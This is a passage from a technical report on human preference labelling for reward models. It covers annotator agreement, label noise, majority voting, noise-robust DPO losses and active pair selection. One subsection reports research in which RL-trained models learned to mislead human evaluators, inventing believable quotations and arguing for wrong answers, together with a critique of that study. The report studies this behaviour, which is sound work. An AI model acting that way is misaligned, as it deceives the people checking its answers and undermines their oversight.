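| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasiveness | Raw agreement; Krippendorff's alpha | 56.0%; 0.118 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Better response and by how much | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
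| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of each response, scored separately | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, before filtering | Better response and by how much | Weighted kappa | 0.489 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Dementia-care responses | Fleiss' kappa | 0.52 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | Reasoning paths | Fleiss' kappa | 0.71 |
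| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, after filtering | Better response and by how much | Weighted kappa | 0.878 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | Better response and by how much | Weighted kappa | 0.890 |

The last two figures are weak evidence of how well annotators agreed, because NVIDIA calculated them after filtering the labels down to the three closest on each pair. If five people chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would match, so keeping the three closest labels would produce perfect agreement on every pair. NVIDIA's seven-level scale makes the effect less extreme, but a buyer comparing vendors should still ask for agreement figures calculated before filtering.

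### What noise costs

We can turn agreement into a price with a simple model. Assume that each pair has one correct label and that each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability $e$. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

$$a=(1-e)^2+e^2.$$

At 73% agreement, $e$ is about 0.16.

To see what those errors cost, take a pair whose true reward gap $\delta$ is close to zero. Without errors, the Bradley–Terry model says the first response wins with probability $\sigma(\delta)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac{\delta}{4}$. With errors, the probability becomes

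$$(1-e)\,\sigma(\delta)+e\,\big(1-\sigma(\delta)\big)\;\approx\;\tfrac12+(1-2e)\,\tfrac{\delta}{4}.$$

Labeling errors at rate $e$ shrink the signal to $1-2e$ times its original size, while the labels still vary about as much as coin tosses. The number of labels needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its size, so a noisy label carries $(1-2e)^2$ times as much information as a clean one. At 73% agreement between annotators, a label carries 0.46 times as much information, and the project needs about 2.2 times as many labels.

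Expanding the first formula gives $(1-2e)^2=2a-1$. When annotators choose each of two options equally often, this quantity equals Cohen's kappa, so kappa directly estimates the share of information that survives. This doesn't hold for weighted kappa or for labels with a tie option.

| Error rate | Agreement | Share of information kept | Labels needed for each clean one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 1.2 |
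| 10% | 82% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 16% | 73% | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 52% | 0.04 | 25 |

These figures assume that all disagreement comes from mistakes. But if annotators made no mistakes and every pair had a reward gap of about 1.7, the Bradley–Terry model would also predict 73% agreement, and no information would be lost. Real disagreement combines mistakes with this expected variation, so 2.2 is better read as an upper estimate for near-tied pairs. On clearer pairs, errors remove more of the information about the exact size of the gap. At a gap of 3, a label with a 16% error rate keeps only about 13% of that information, though a few labels will still show which response is better.

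The table suggests that extra noise should do little harm at first and a great deal later. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found this pattern in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model's labels as correct, corrupted them at rates from 5% to 50%, and trained a 770-million-parameter model on them with DPO. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model with 45% of labels wrong, and made it worse only when the labels were completely random.

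The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, trained larger models on Anthropic's data and saw a more gradual decline. The win rate of plain DPO fell from 59.3% with 20% of labels flipped to 56.8% with 30% and 53.4% with 40%. Both experiments used artificial errors and AI judges, so they are a better guide to the general pattern than to the loss in a particular project.

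Reward models' results can also differ widely depending on which real dataset they are trained on. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on Anthropic's data, the volunteer-made Open Assistant dataset or the first HelpSteer scored no more than 60% on the hard chat questions in RewardBench. The same kind of model trained on HelpSteer2 scored over 80%. NVIDIA attributes the difference to data quality, but the datasets also contain different prompts and responses.

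### Three labels on one pair or one label on three

Many projects collect several labels for each pair and use the majority vote. With three annotators who each have error rate $e$, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which happens with probability $3e^2(1-e)+e^3$. At a 16% error rate this is about 7%, so the vote provides about 0.74 of a clean label's information. Labeling three different pairs once each provides $3\times0.46=1.38$ clean labels' worth, almost twice as much information for the same number of labels.

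Recording that a vote was split two to one, instead of just naming the winner, raises 0.74 only to 0.77. Majority voting does relatively better when labels are noisier, but even as the error rate approaches 50%, labeling three separate pairs once each still provides a third more information than a majority vote of three labels on one pair. Under this model, a project that only needs training data should label each pair once and let the reward model average out the errors.

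Repetition can still be worth paying for in three situations.

First, new pairs may be expensive. At a 16% error rate, labeling one pair three times is better value once a new prompt and its responses cost more than about 2.3 times as much as a label. That threshold is about $6.40 at the general project's rates and $160 at the expert project's. Prompts from users usually cost far less, but a case a doctor has to write from scratch may cost more.

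Better labels also improve test sets. If 16% of test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores only 84%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores about 70%. Random errors shouldn't change which of two models scores higher, but they shrink the gap between them and hide how accurate either model is. A perfect model would score 93% if each test label were the majority of three labels, and 97% with five.

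Finally, a set of shared pairs lets a team find its weakest annotators without knowing the right answers. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 82% of pairs, but each agrees with annotator 3 on only 66%. With $a_{ij}$ for the agreement between annotators $i$ and $j$, annotator 3's error rate $e_3$ follows from

$$(1-2e_3)^2=\frac{(2a_{13}-1)(2a_{23}-1)}{2a_{12}-1}=\frac{0.32\times0.32}{0.64}=0.16,$$

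which gives 30%. The other two make errors 10% of the time. A couple of hundred shared pairs are enough for a rough estimate, since the standard error of each agreement figure is then about 3 points. This only works if annotators err independently, and someone with unusual tastes will look the same as someone careless.

### When disagreement is not error

Zhang and colleagues studied pairs where annotators preferred different responses, excluding those where nobody had more than a slight preference. These conflicts made up 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 conflicts in each dataset, then classified another 50 from each. A conflict could have several causes.

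Length was the most common factor, appearing in 38% of the MultiPref conflicts and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Formatting contributed to 20% of the conflicts in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. In about a fifth of conflicts, the request was unclear. When a prompt said to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one response described a robust, scalable database and the other displayed a command prompt ready for input, both of which are reasonable readings of the request. Factual and other errors in the responses played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref conflicts and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

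The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. That may be too strong. Almost any two responses differ in length, so a reader looking for a reason for the disagreement can nearly always point to length, even if an annotator was careless. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Still, the examples make it hard to believe that every minority vote is a mistake.

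A more direct test would be to show annotators some of the same pairs again a week later. If disagreement comes from random slips, people should disagree with their earlier selves about as often as with each other, but if it comes from differences in taste, they should disagree with themselves much less often.

Collecting more labels helps correct slips, but it doesn't resolve real disagreement. If half of all users want a short answer and half want a long one, a thousand labels will still be split about evenly. A team then has to clarify the prompt, decide in its instructions which kind of answer it wants, or train for different groups separately. It can't find the pairs that divide annotators if each pair has only one label, which is a good reason to label at least a sample several times.

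Ordinary reward models do poorly on contested pairs, where annotators disagree about which response is better. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the majority votes in MultiPref. On pairs where annotators agreed, it gave the response it scored higher a 79% chance of winning on average. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the average was still 66%. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67% and 58%, but the model remained about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Their model that predicts a range of rewards for each response scored 0.16 higher on a standard measure of how well a model tells contested pairs from agreed ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.

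### Mistakes that annotators share

If every annotator always picks the longer response, agreement is perfect but the labels are worthless as a guide to quality. Milder shared biases are harder to notice. Suppose each annotator makes random errors 16% of the time, but on a tenth of pairs all of them prefer a long, confident wrong answer. Agreement rises from 73% to 76%, while the share of wrong labels rises from 16% to 24%. Majority voting can't bring that share below 10%, however many annotators vote, because they are all wrong on the same tenth of pairs.

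*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when they are long, assertive or flattering. Formatting can have a similar effect. Lambert warns that such biases pass easily from the data into the model, and that overoptimisation then amplifies them.

A bias towards one side of the screen is easier to deal with. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues couldn't tell whether people were more impressed by what they read last or whether stronger models had written more of the second responses. Showing the responses in random order turns this bias into ordinary noise. It doesn't reduce biases towards length or flattery, because a long or flattering response is still long or flattering in either position.

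To test for these biases, a team can pad a response without adding information, or add a compliment to the user, and ask annotators to compare it with the original. If annotators prefer the altered version more than half the time, the team should change the instructions it gives them before it collects more labels.

#### Training against people who cannot check

Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can make wrong answers more convincing. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The rewards came from two different reward models for the questions and two simple tests for the programs. The researchers then paid 35 people to check the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to check the programs,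 with ten minutes per program. They paid more for correct judgements.

After training, people judged more of the outputs correct, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. People also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
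| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more believable quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests students wrote. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so their mistakes didn't come from reduced effort. Majority voting wouldn't have helped either. If each evaluator independently accepts a wrong answer 65% of the time, a majority of three accepts it 72% of the time.

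*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found serious problems in the original paper's code. During training, the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never received the passages. Training could therefore do little to encourage correct answers, which left the model almost nothing to learn except how to sound convincing.

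The critics repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. With the original set-up, they too saw the reward rise without a gain in accuracy. They then switched to a newer model that could read the full passages, gave the reward model the passages too, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

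The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, the other question-answering experiment or the programming experiment, though they found that about 30% of the programming problem descriptions had also been cut short. The original team told them it had deliberately limited the information because real evaluators can't check everything either. Even so, the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary reward-model RL teaches models to mislead people. It shows more clearly what can happen when nobody in the training loop can check the answers.

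Paid evaluators with a few minutes per item accepted 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs even before reinforcement learning had made the outputs more persuasive. Comparisons collected under the same conditions would probably contain many similar errors.

### Checks and repairs

The cheapest checks come first, because they stop bad labels from entering the data.

#### Gold questions

*Gold questions* are pairs with known answers, which a team mixes in with the ordinary work. If an annotator's true accuracy is 84%, a score based on 50 gold questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so the team can use it to identify someone who is guessing but not to tell good annotators from very good ones. The known answers should be beyond dispute, or the team will dismiss people for their tastes. In some pairs, the worse response should be longer, better formatted or more flattering than the better one.

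Annotators who pass attention checks can still disagree often. The people who judged persuasiveness for *STATe-of-Thoughts* had all passed two such checks but agreed on only 56% of pairs.

#### Adjudication

In *adjudication*, another person decides the pairs that annotators disagree on. Collecting two labels per pair, and a third only when the first two differ, gives the same result as a majority vote of three. At 73% agreement, this takes an average of 2.27 labels per pair instead of 3. If the third person is an expert who errs only 5% of the time, about 4% of the final labels are wrong, compared with 7% for a majority of three ordinary annotators. The expert's reasons also help improve the instructions.

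#### Filtering

A team can also remove labels that look doubtful. Gao, Alon and Metzler dropped pairs whose two responses had similar rewards. This helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though the best thresholds removed more than half of the data. It didn't help with random errors, which affect clear pairs just as often. Stricter filtering eventually did harm because too little data remained. These results are probably optimistic because the filter used the same reward model that defined the right answers, and real projects don't have access to such a model.

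Agreement can also be used to filter preference pairs. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) describes a grammar correction project that kept only the pairs on which all three AI judges agreed. Among pairs where human annotators reached a consensus, that consensus matched the AI label on 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones. The check covered only 50 pairs of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

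*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) audited five open DPO datasets with a reward model: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. In the first four, the reward model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to spot.

The reward model also makes mistakes, so the 20% to 30% of labels it disagrees with may not all be wrong. If it agrees with 75% of labels and is wrong 15% of the time, independently of errors in the labels, then about 14% of the labels are wrong. A second reward model gave similar results, but the two models could share a bias.

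The audit team then built its own mixture, UltraMix. The first version kept only pairs with good prompts and labels that the reward model confirmed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these 170,000 pairs averaged 54.2 across 14 benchmarks, barely above the 54.0 it averaged with TuluDPO, and it did worse at following instructions and writing code. The team added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, then 3,000 pairs on information-seeking and reasoning with prompts of only average quality. The average rose to 56.0, and the dataset was still 30% smaller than TuluDPO. The strict filter had therefore thrown out useful data, and some of the final gain came from a better mix of tasks rather than cleaner labels.

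#### Relabelling

A team can send doubtful pairs to new annotators instead of dropping them. Suppose 16% of labels are wrong and a reward model, trained on other pairs, picks the right response 75% of the time. Its choices will differ from a third of the labels, including three-quarters of the wrong ones. But only 36% of those labels will be wrong, so reversing them all automatically would create more errors than it fixed.

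The error model from earlier gives a rough comparison of the options:

| Method | Labels per original pair | Information kept per original pair |
|---|---|---|
| One label, no repair | 1 | 0.46 |
| One label, drop disputed pairs | 1 | 0.52 |
| One label, two more on disputed pairs | 1.66 | 0.70 |
| Two labels, a third if they differ | 2.27 | 0.74 |
| Three labels | 3 | 0.74 |

Relabelling only the disputed pairs achieves nearly as much as labelling everything three times, at little more than half the cost. Spending the same 1.66 labels on new pairs would give 0.77, so relabelling makes most sense when new pairs are expensive or the data will be used for testing. These estimates assume that the reward model and the annotators make unrelated mistakes. If both favour long answers, the reward model will confirm labels that wrongly prefer the longer answer.

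#### Noise-robust losses

The last option is to leave the labels alone and change the training loss. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and $\ell(\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ the usual loss. Two variants of DPO use an estimated error rate $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{cDPO: }(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta),\qquad \text{rDPO: }\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

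Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats each label as probably right. Its loss is lowest at a finite gap, about 1.7 for an error rate of 16%, so training doesn't push the model to become ever more certain about a label that might be wrong. Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the expected effect of the flipped labels and divides the result by $1-2\varepsilon$. If the assumed error rate $\varepsilon$ is correct, the average rDPO loss over noisy labels equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean ones. The division also magnifies random variation, so rDPO removes the bias but doesn't recover the lost information.

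Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid having to estimate the error rate. They use losses for which $\ell(\Delta)+\ell(-\Delta)$ is always the same constant $K$. If a fraction $e$ of labels are flipped at random, the average loss is

$$(1-e)\,\ell(\Delta)+e\,\big(K-\ell(\Delta)\big)=(1-2e)\,\ell(\Delta)+eK.$$

The noise rescales the loss and adds a constant, neither of which changes where the minimum lies.

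Zhu and colleagues compared several methods after flipping 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a set of simulated preference data. The figures are win rates judged by a GPT model:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| cDPO | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| rDPO | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| SamS, which filters pairs | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| PORT, their own method | 67.6% | 53.6% |

PORT works on individual tokens, reducing the weight of positions where the policy assigns a much higher probability to the rejected response's token than to the chosen one's, on the theory that the label there may be wrong. It beat plain DPO by a wide margin, but the researchers chose PORT's settings by search and ran all the competing methods themselves. On real data, the rule could also reduce the weight of correct labels when the policy is confidently wrong, and those are the labels it is most important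 for the model to learn from.

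## Choosing which pairs people should judge

Having people judge responses costs more than generating them. A team that samples eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts has 280,000 possible pairs, but may have the money to label only 10,000. In *active selection*, the team labels the pairs it expects to learn most from instead of drawing them at random. If this works, the team can buy fewer labels. In *pruning*, a team drops pairs from a dataset that people have already labelled, which saves training compute but no annotation money. Papers on both tend to claim better results from less data, so a buyer should check which method a paper describes.

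### How much one label can teach

If an annotator prefers the first of two responses with probability $p$, one label provides $p(1-p)$ of Fisher information about the reward gap between the responses under the Bradley–Terry model. After $n$ labels on the pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$.

One label on a 50–50 pair carries 0.25 units of information about the difference in reward between the two responses, compared with 0.09 for a 90–10 pair and about 0.01 for a 99–1 pair. With 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.20 for the 50–50 pair and 0.33 for the 90–10 pair. This suggests *uncertainty sampling*, which means labeling the pairs that the current reward model puts closest to 50–50.

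That rule alone can mislead, because people disagree most about near-ties, where the answer matters least. If people split 51–49 on a pair, the majority of 1,000 annotators would favour the better response only about three-quarters of the time, whereas with a 90–10 split, the majority of just three would favour it 97% of the time. The formula measures how precisely we learn the size of the gap, but developers mostly need to know which response is better.

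A prediction of 50% can also mean two different things. If ten reward models trained on slightly different data all predict that people are split 50-50, another label will hardly change those predictions. If five predict 90% and five predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but one label gives about 0.53 bits of information about which five are right, compared with none in the first case. Many active methods therefore train an *ensemble*, a group of models, and look for pairs on which its members disagree.

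Even real disagreement between models may not be worth resolving. If both responses are rambling answers that the policy would almost never write, learning which is worse would have little effect on what users see.

### Choosing pairs that cover the unknowns

*D-optimal design*, a method from classical statistics, selects pairs by how much information their labels would provide as a set. *Reviving The Classics*, a 2025 paper, adapts this kind of design to Bradley–Terry reward models.

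Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, and let $z$ be the difference between two responses' features. The information collected so far is the matrix

$$H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^{\top}.$$

The weights that remain plausible form an ellipsoid, whose volume shrinks as the determinant of $H$ grows. D-optimal design picks the pairs that make this determinant as large as possible. Adding one pair gives

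$$\det\!\big(H+p(1-p)zz^{\top}\big)=\det(H)\,\big[1+p(1-p)\,z^{\top}H^{-1}z\big].$$

The term $z^{\top}H^{-1}z$ is the variance of the model's estimate of that pair's reward gap. A pair therefore scores well if its label is hard to predict and the model's estimates are uncertain for the features on which the responses differ.

For example, suppose past labels have supplied 100 units of information about length and 4 about accuracy. Labeling a 50–50 pair that differs by one unit in length raises the determinant of the information matrix by 0.25%. Labeling a 90–10 pair that differs by one unit in accuracy raises it by 2.25%, nine times as much, even though that label is easier to predict.

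The rule also avoids near-duplicates. Once a pair is in the batch, $H$ grows in that pair's direction, so similar pairs become less valuable. Uncertainty sampling doesn't account for this similarity and could fill a batch of 50 with versions of the same close comparison.

D-optimal design can favor pairs where the size of the gap is very uncertain even though it is fairly clear which response is better. To avoid this, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proposes scoring each pair by subtracting the size of its estimated gap from the half-width of the gap's confidence interval, then labeling the pair with the highest score. A gap of $3\pm2$ scores $-1$, which is negative because the whole interval is above zero. A gap of $0.5\pm1$ scores 0.5, so annotators judge that pair first, even though its interval is narrower.

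Zhao and Jun's clearest theoretical example has $d$ unrelated pairs, one with a tiny reward gap $\epsilon$ and the rest with a gap of 1. Under a rule based only on interval width, people keep labelling every pair until the hardest one is settled, which takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. Under Zhao and Jun's rule, they stop labelling each pair once it is settled, which takes about $d+1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

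But half of those 200 labels go to a single nearly tied pair. Under the theory, a reward model succeeds only if it ranks every pair correctly, even those that matter little. Zhao and Jun acknowledge that they have not worked out how the reward model's accuracy affects the final policy.

### Choosing pairs for the final policy

In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) instead ask which labels would bring a policy trained with DPO closest to the best possible one, as measured by reward minus the KL penalty.

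1. Small errors in the policy's parameters matter only if they change what the policy is likely to say. A matrix $I$, the Fisher information of the policy, measures this sensitivity. If the parameters are off by $\Delta$, the policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times $\Delta^{\top}I\Delta$.
2. The labels determine how large $\Delta$ is in each direction. If $\Sigma$ is the average of $zz^{\top}$ over the chosen pairs, where $z$ now measures how the policy's implicit reward gap responds to its parameters, the typical squared error after $n$ labels shrinks like $\Sigma^{-1}/n$.
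3. Together, these give a shortfall of at most a constant times $\mathrm{tr}(I\Sigma^{-1})/n$, where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A matching lower bound, averaged over possible true parameters, shows that no training method can do better by more than a constant factor. The best set of pairs is therefore the one with the smallest trace.
4. Both matrices depend on the best policy, which nobody knows yet. If the reference policy is close enough to it, using the reference policy's parameters instead costs little.

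A small example shows how the policy-based rule differs from D-optimal design. Suppose errors in one direction matter 100 times as much to the policy as errors in another. D-optimal design splits the labels evenly, which gives a trace of $1/0.5+0.01/0.5=2.02$. The policy-based rule puts 91% of the labels in the important direction, which reduces the trace to 1.21. D-optimal design would need 67% more labels to get an equally good policy.

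Han and colleagues leave the factor $p(1-p)$ out of $\Sigma$. Because they assume that reward gaps are bounded, this changes the result by no more than a constant, though that constant may be large when people would split 99–1 on some pairs. Without the factor, a team can choose every pair before collecting any labels, which suits a vendor that wants the whole batch at once. Zhao and Jun's rule requires retraining between batches.

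The theory also assumes that the model can represent the best policy exactly. For real language models, Han and colleagues approximate the sensitivities with the model's internal representation of each response's last token, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply.

### Tests of these rules

In simulations that match the theory, the gap to the best policy was 4% to 44% smaller with Han and colleagues' rule than with Dope, a D-optimal method, and 58% to 61% smaller than with a one-batch version of ActiveDPO. Choosing pairs at random was less efficient than using their rule, particularly with few labels.

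They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. Choosing 175 of 1,000 prompts with their rule gave more reward for the same KL divergence than taking the first 175. So did choosing one of the 28 possible pairs among eight responses rather than taking the first two. The responses were independent samples, so taking the first two is equivalent to picking a random pair. This makes the test fair, though it was very small.

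Their larger test is harder to interpret. They trained Pythia-2.8B on 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and had GPT-4.1 compare each policy's responses with the chosen responses in the dataset. Policies trained on the pairs they selected won more often than policies trained on the first pairs in the file. But if the file groups similar pairs together, the first pairs may differ from a random sample. The team had also fine-tuned the starting model on the chosen response from every pair, so the model had already learned something from all 160,800 labels.

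Zhao and Jun included random choice among their five baselines. They kept a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model frozen, trained a linear reward model on top of it, and revealed Anthropic's existing human labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, their rule gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than any baseline. D-optimal design started well but stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. The reward models were also used to pick the best of eight new responses. Two larger reward models, used as judges, favoured the picks from Zhao and Jun's rule at all three label budgets, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

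Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs the model is least sure about, did worst in a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 near-ties. It kept choosing the near-ties, which all differed along the same direction, so the labels gave little information about other directions.

### Why random choice is hard to beat

Other experiments found no benefit from selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, in which the current policy writes the responses. Its active selection rule picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Reward models and models from the GPT-5 family labeled the pairs.

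Neither random choice nor active selection won consistently across helpfulness, harmlessness and general instructions. On the harmlessness task, random choice gave higher win rates with GPT-5-mini as the judge, but active selection better preserved scores on general benchmarks. Each cycle of active selection took about 20 times as long as one of random choice.

The exception was Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With random pairs, some runs collapsed, and average benchmark accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points, depending on the reward model. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, which are stronger base models, showed much smaller differences between the two methods, so active selection may protect a fragile model from collapse without making labels more efficient.

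Oh and colleagues suggest that random samples from a capable model are already varied and relevant, so a selection rule can improve little on them. They tested only one rule, and others might still help.

Results with simulated labels may also not carry over to people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests several reward-learning methods on simulated control tasks, mostly using labels from a program that always prefers the higher-scoring behaviour. When the researchers used crowdworkers' labels instead, no method did better with active selection than with randomly chosen pairs. They designed their method for a single annotator and left disagreement among several to later work. None of the methods predicted the human labels well, so the test is weak evidence about what a better reward model could do, but it is a reason not to assume that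 annotators behave like a consistent program.

#### Large gaps instead of close calls

Some of the strongest evidence against choosing uncertain pairs comes from researchers who favour active selection. For *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 models answer each prompt in UltraFeedback, used different rules to choose one pair per prompt, and had an AI judge label it. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on each dataset. The figures show the improvement over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1:

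| How the pair was chosen | DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two likely best responses (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| 32-billion against 0.6-billion Qwen model, no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

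For DPO, choosing the most uncertain pair worked worse than choosing at random. Pairing two strong responses was also worse than random, perhaps because the policy learned little from the difference between them. Rules that selected pairs with a large gap did far better, and 5,000 to 10,000 of those pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random choice came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, but DRTS also led on the other three benchmarks.

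The information formula covers only the label, but DPO also learns from the contrast between the two responses. A pair with an obvious winner can therefore be useful for DPO even though its label is predictable. For example, nobody judged the pairs in the last row of the table, and the developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better. Those pairs gave the best DPO result, but they also produced by far the worst reward model.

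A team that selects pairs with large gaps should therefore consider whether people need to label them. Human judgement is more useful where the answer isn't obvious, and a model can label the easy pairs.

Choosing pairs at random was also a stronger baseline for reward models than for DPO. Melikidze and colleagues' best selection rules needed about 40,000 pairs to train a reward model that matched one trained on the full dataset, probably because a reward model benefits from seeing many kinds of response.

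#### How large the saving might be

The largest reported saving in labels comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on fewer than 20,000 labels and matched ordinary reward-model RL trained on 200,000. They project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

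The tenfold saving is measured against an offline baseline, so it includes more than the gain from choosing pairs well. The method uses an ensemble to choose pairs, but it also updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 prompts and changes the reinforcement learning rule to keep training stable. The baseline does none of this, and all its responses come from the original model, so some of the saving must come from on-policy data. The labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose choices had a random element but did not vary with fatigue or changing tastes, as people's can.

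| Experiment | Model trained | Who labelled | Labels | Result against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, film reviews | GPT-2 Large | Sentiment classifier | 175 | Better balance of reward and divergence |
| Han and colleagues, Anthropic data | Pythia-2.8B | Crowdworkers | 80,400 and 96,480 | No random baseline; higher win rates than with the first pairs in the file |
| Zhao and Jun | Linear reward model on Gemma 2 2B | Crowdworkers | Batches of 50 | Higher accuracy; less certain gains in best-of-8 |
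| Oh and colleagues | Four models, 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Drawn from 10,000 examples per task | No consistent gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B | AI judge | Up to about 60,000 | Worse for uncertain pairs, better for large gaps (DPO) |
| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma 9B | Reward model | Under 20,000 | Tenfold saving, but against an offline method |

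However, a small gain in accuracy can correspond to a large saving in labels. Bai and colleagues found that doubling the data adds about one percentage point of reward-model accuracy, so a selection rule that made each label as useful as two would also add only about one point at a fixed budget. A team with 1,000 test comparisons could easily miss a gain that small, even though the rule would have halved its annotation bill for the same accuracy. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weaker evidence against selection than it sounds, and a small gain that has not been replicated is weak evidence for it.

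The extra computation matters less when people supply the labels. Saving a tenth of 10,000 comparisons is worth about $8,400 at the general project's rates, enough to buy 2,800 GPU-hours at $3 each, and about $211,000 at the expert project's rates. Oh and colleagues' twentyfold slowdown is a serious objection when AI labels cost almost nothing, but a much weaker one when a specialist spends 15 minutes on each pair.

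A team can test a selection rule on its own data by choosing half the pairs in a pilot with the rule and half at random, then training a model on each half. Both models must be tested on randomly chosen pairs, because pairs chosen by the rule don't represent what users ask. If the models perform about equally well, random choice is the safer default, since its labels will remain useful when the team changes its model or selection rule.

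### Pruning data that people have already labelled

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use a model already trained with DPO to prune labelled pairs. For each pair, they subtract the rejected response's implicit reward from the chosen one's, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest difference. They argue that these pairs produce the largest training updates.

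The reward models started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the policies came from running DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. The table shows the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and the policies' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, both in per cent. SHP contains human preferences, and the other datasets are synthetic.

| Dataset | Reward model: random tenth | Selected tenth | All data | DPO: random tenth | Selected tenth | All data |
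|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 68.8 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 16.6 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
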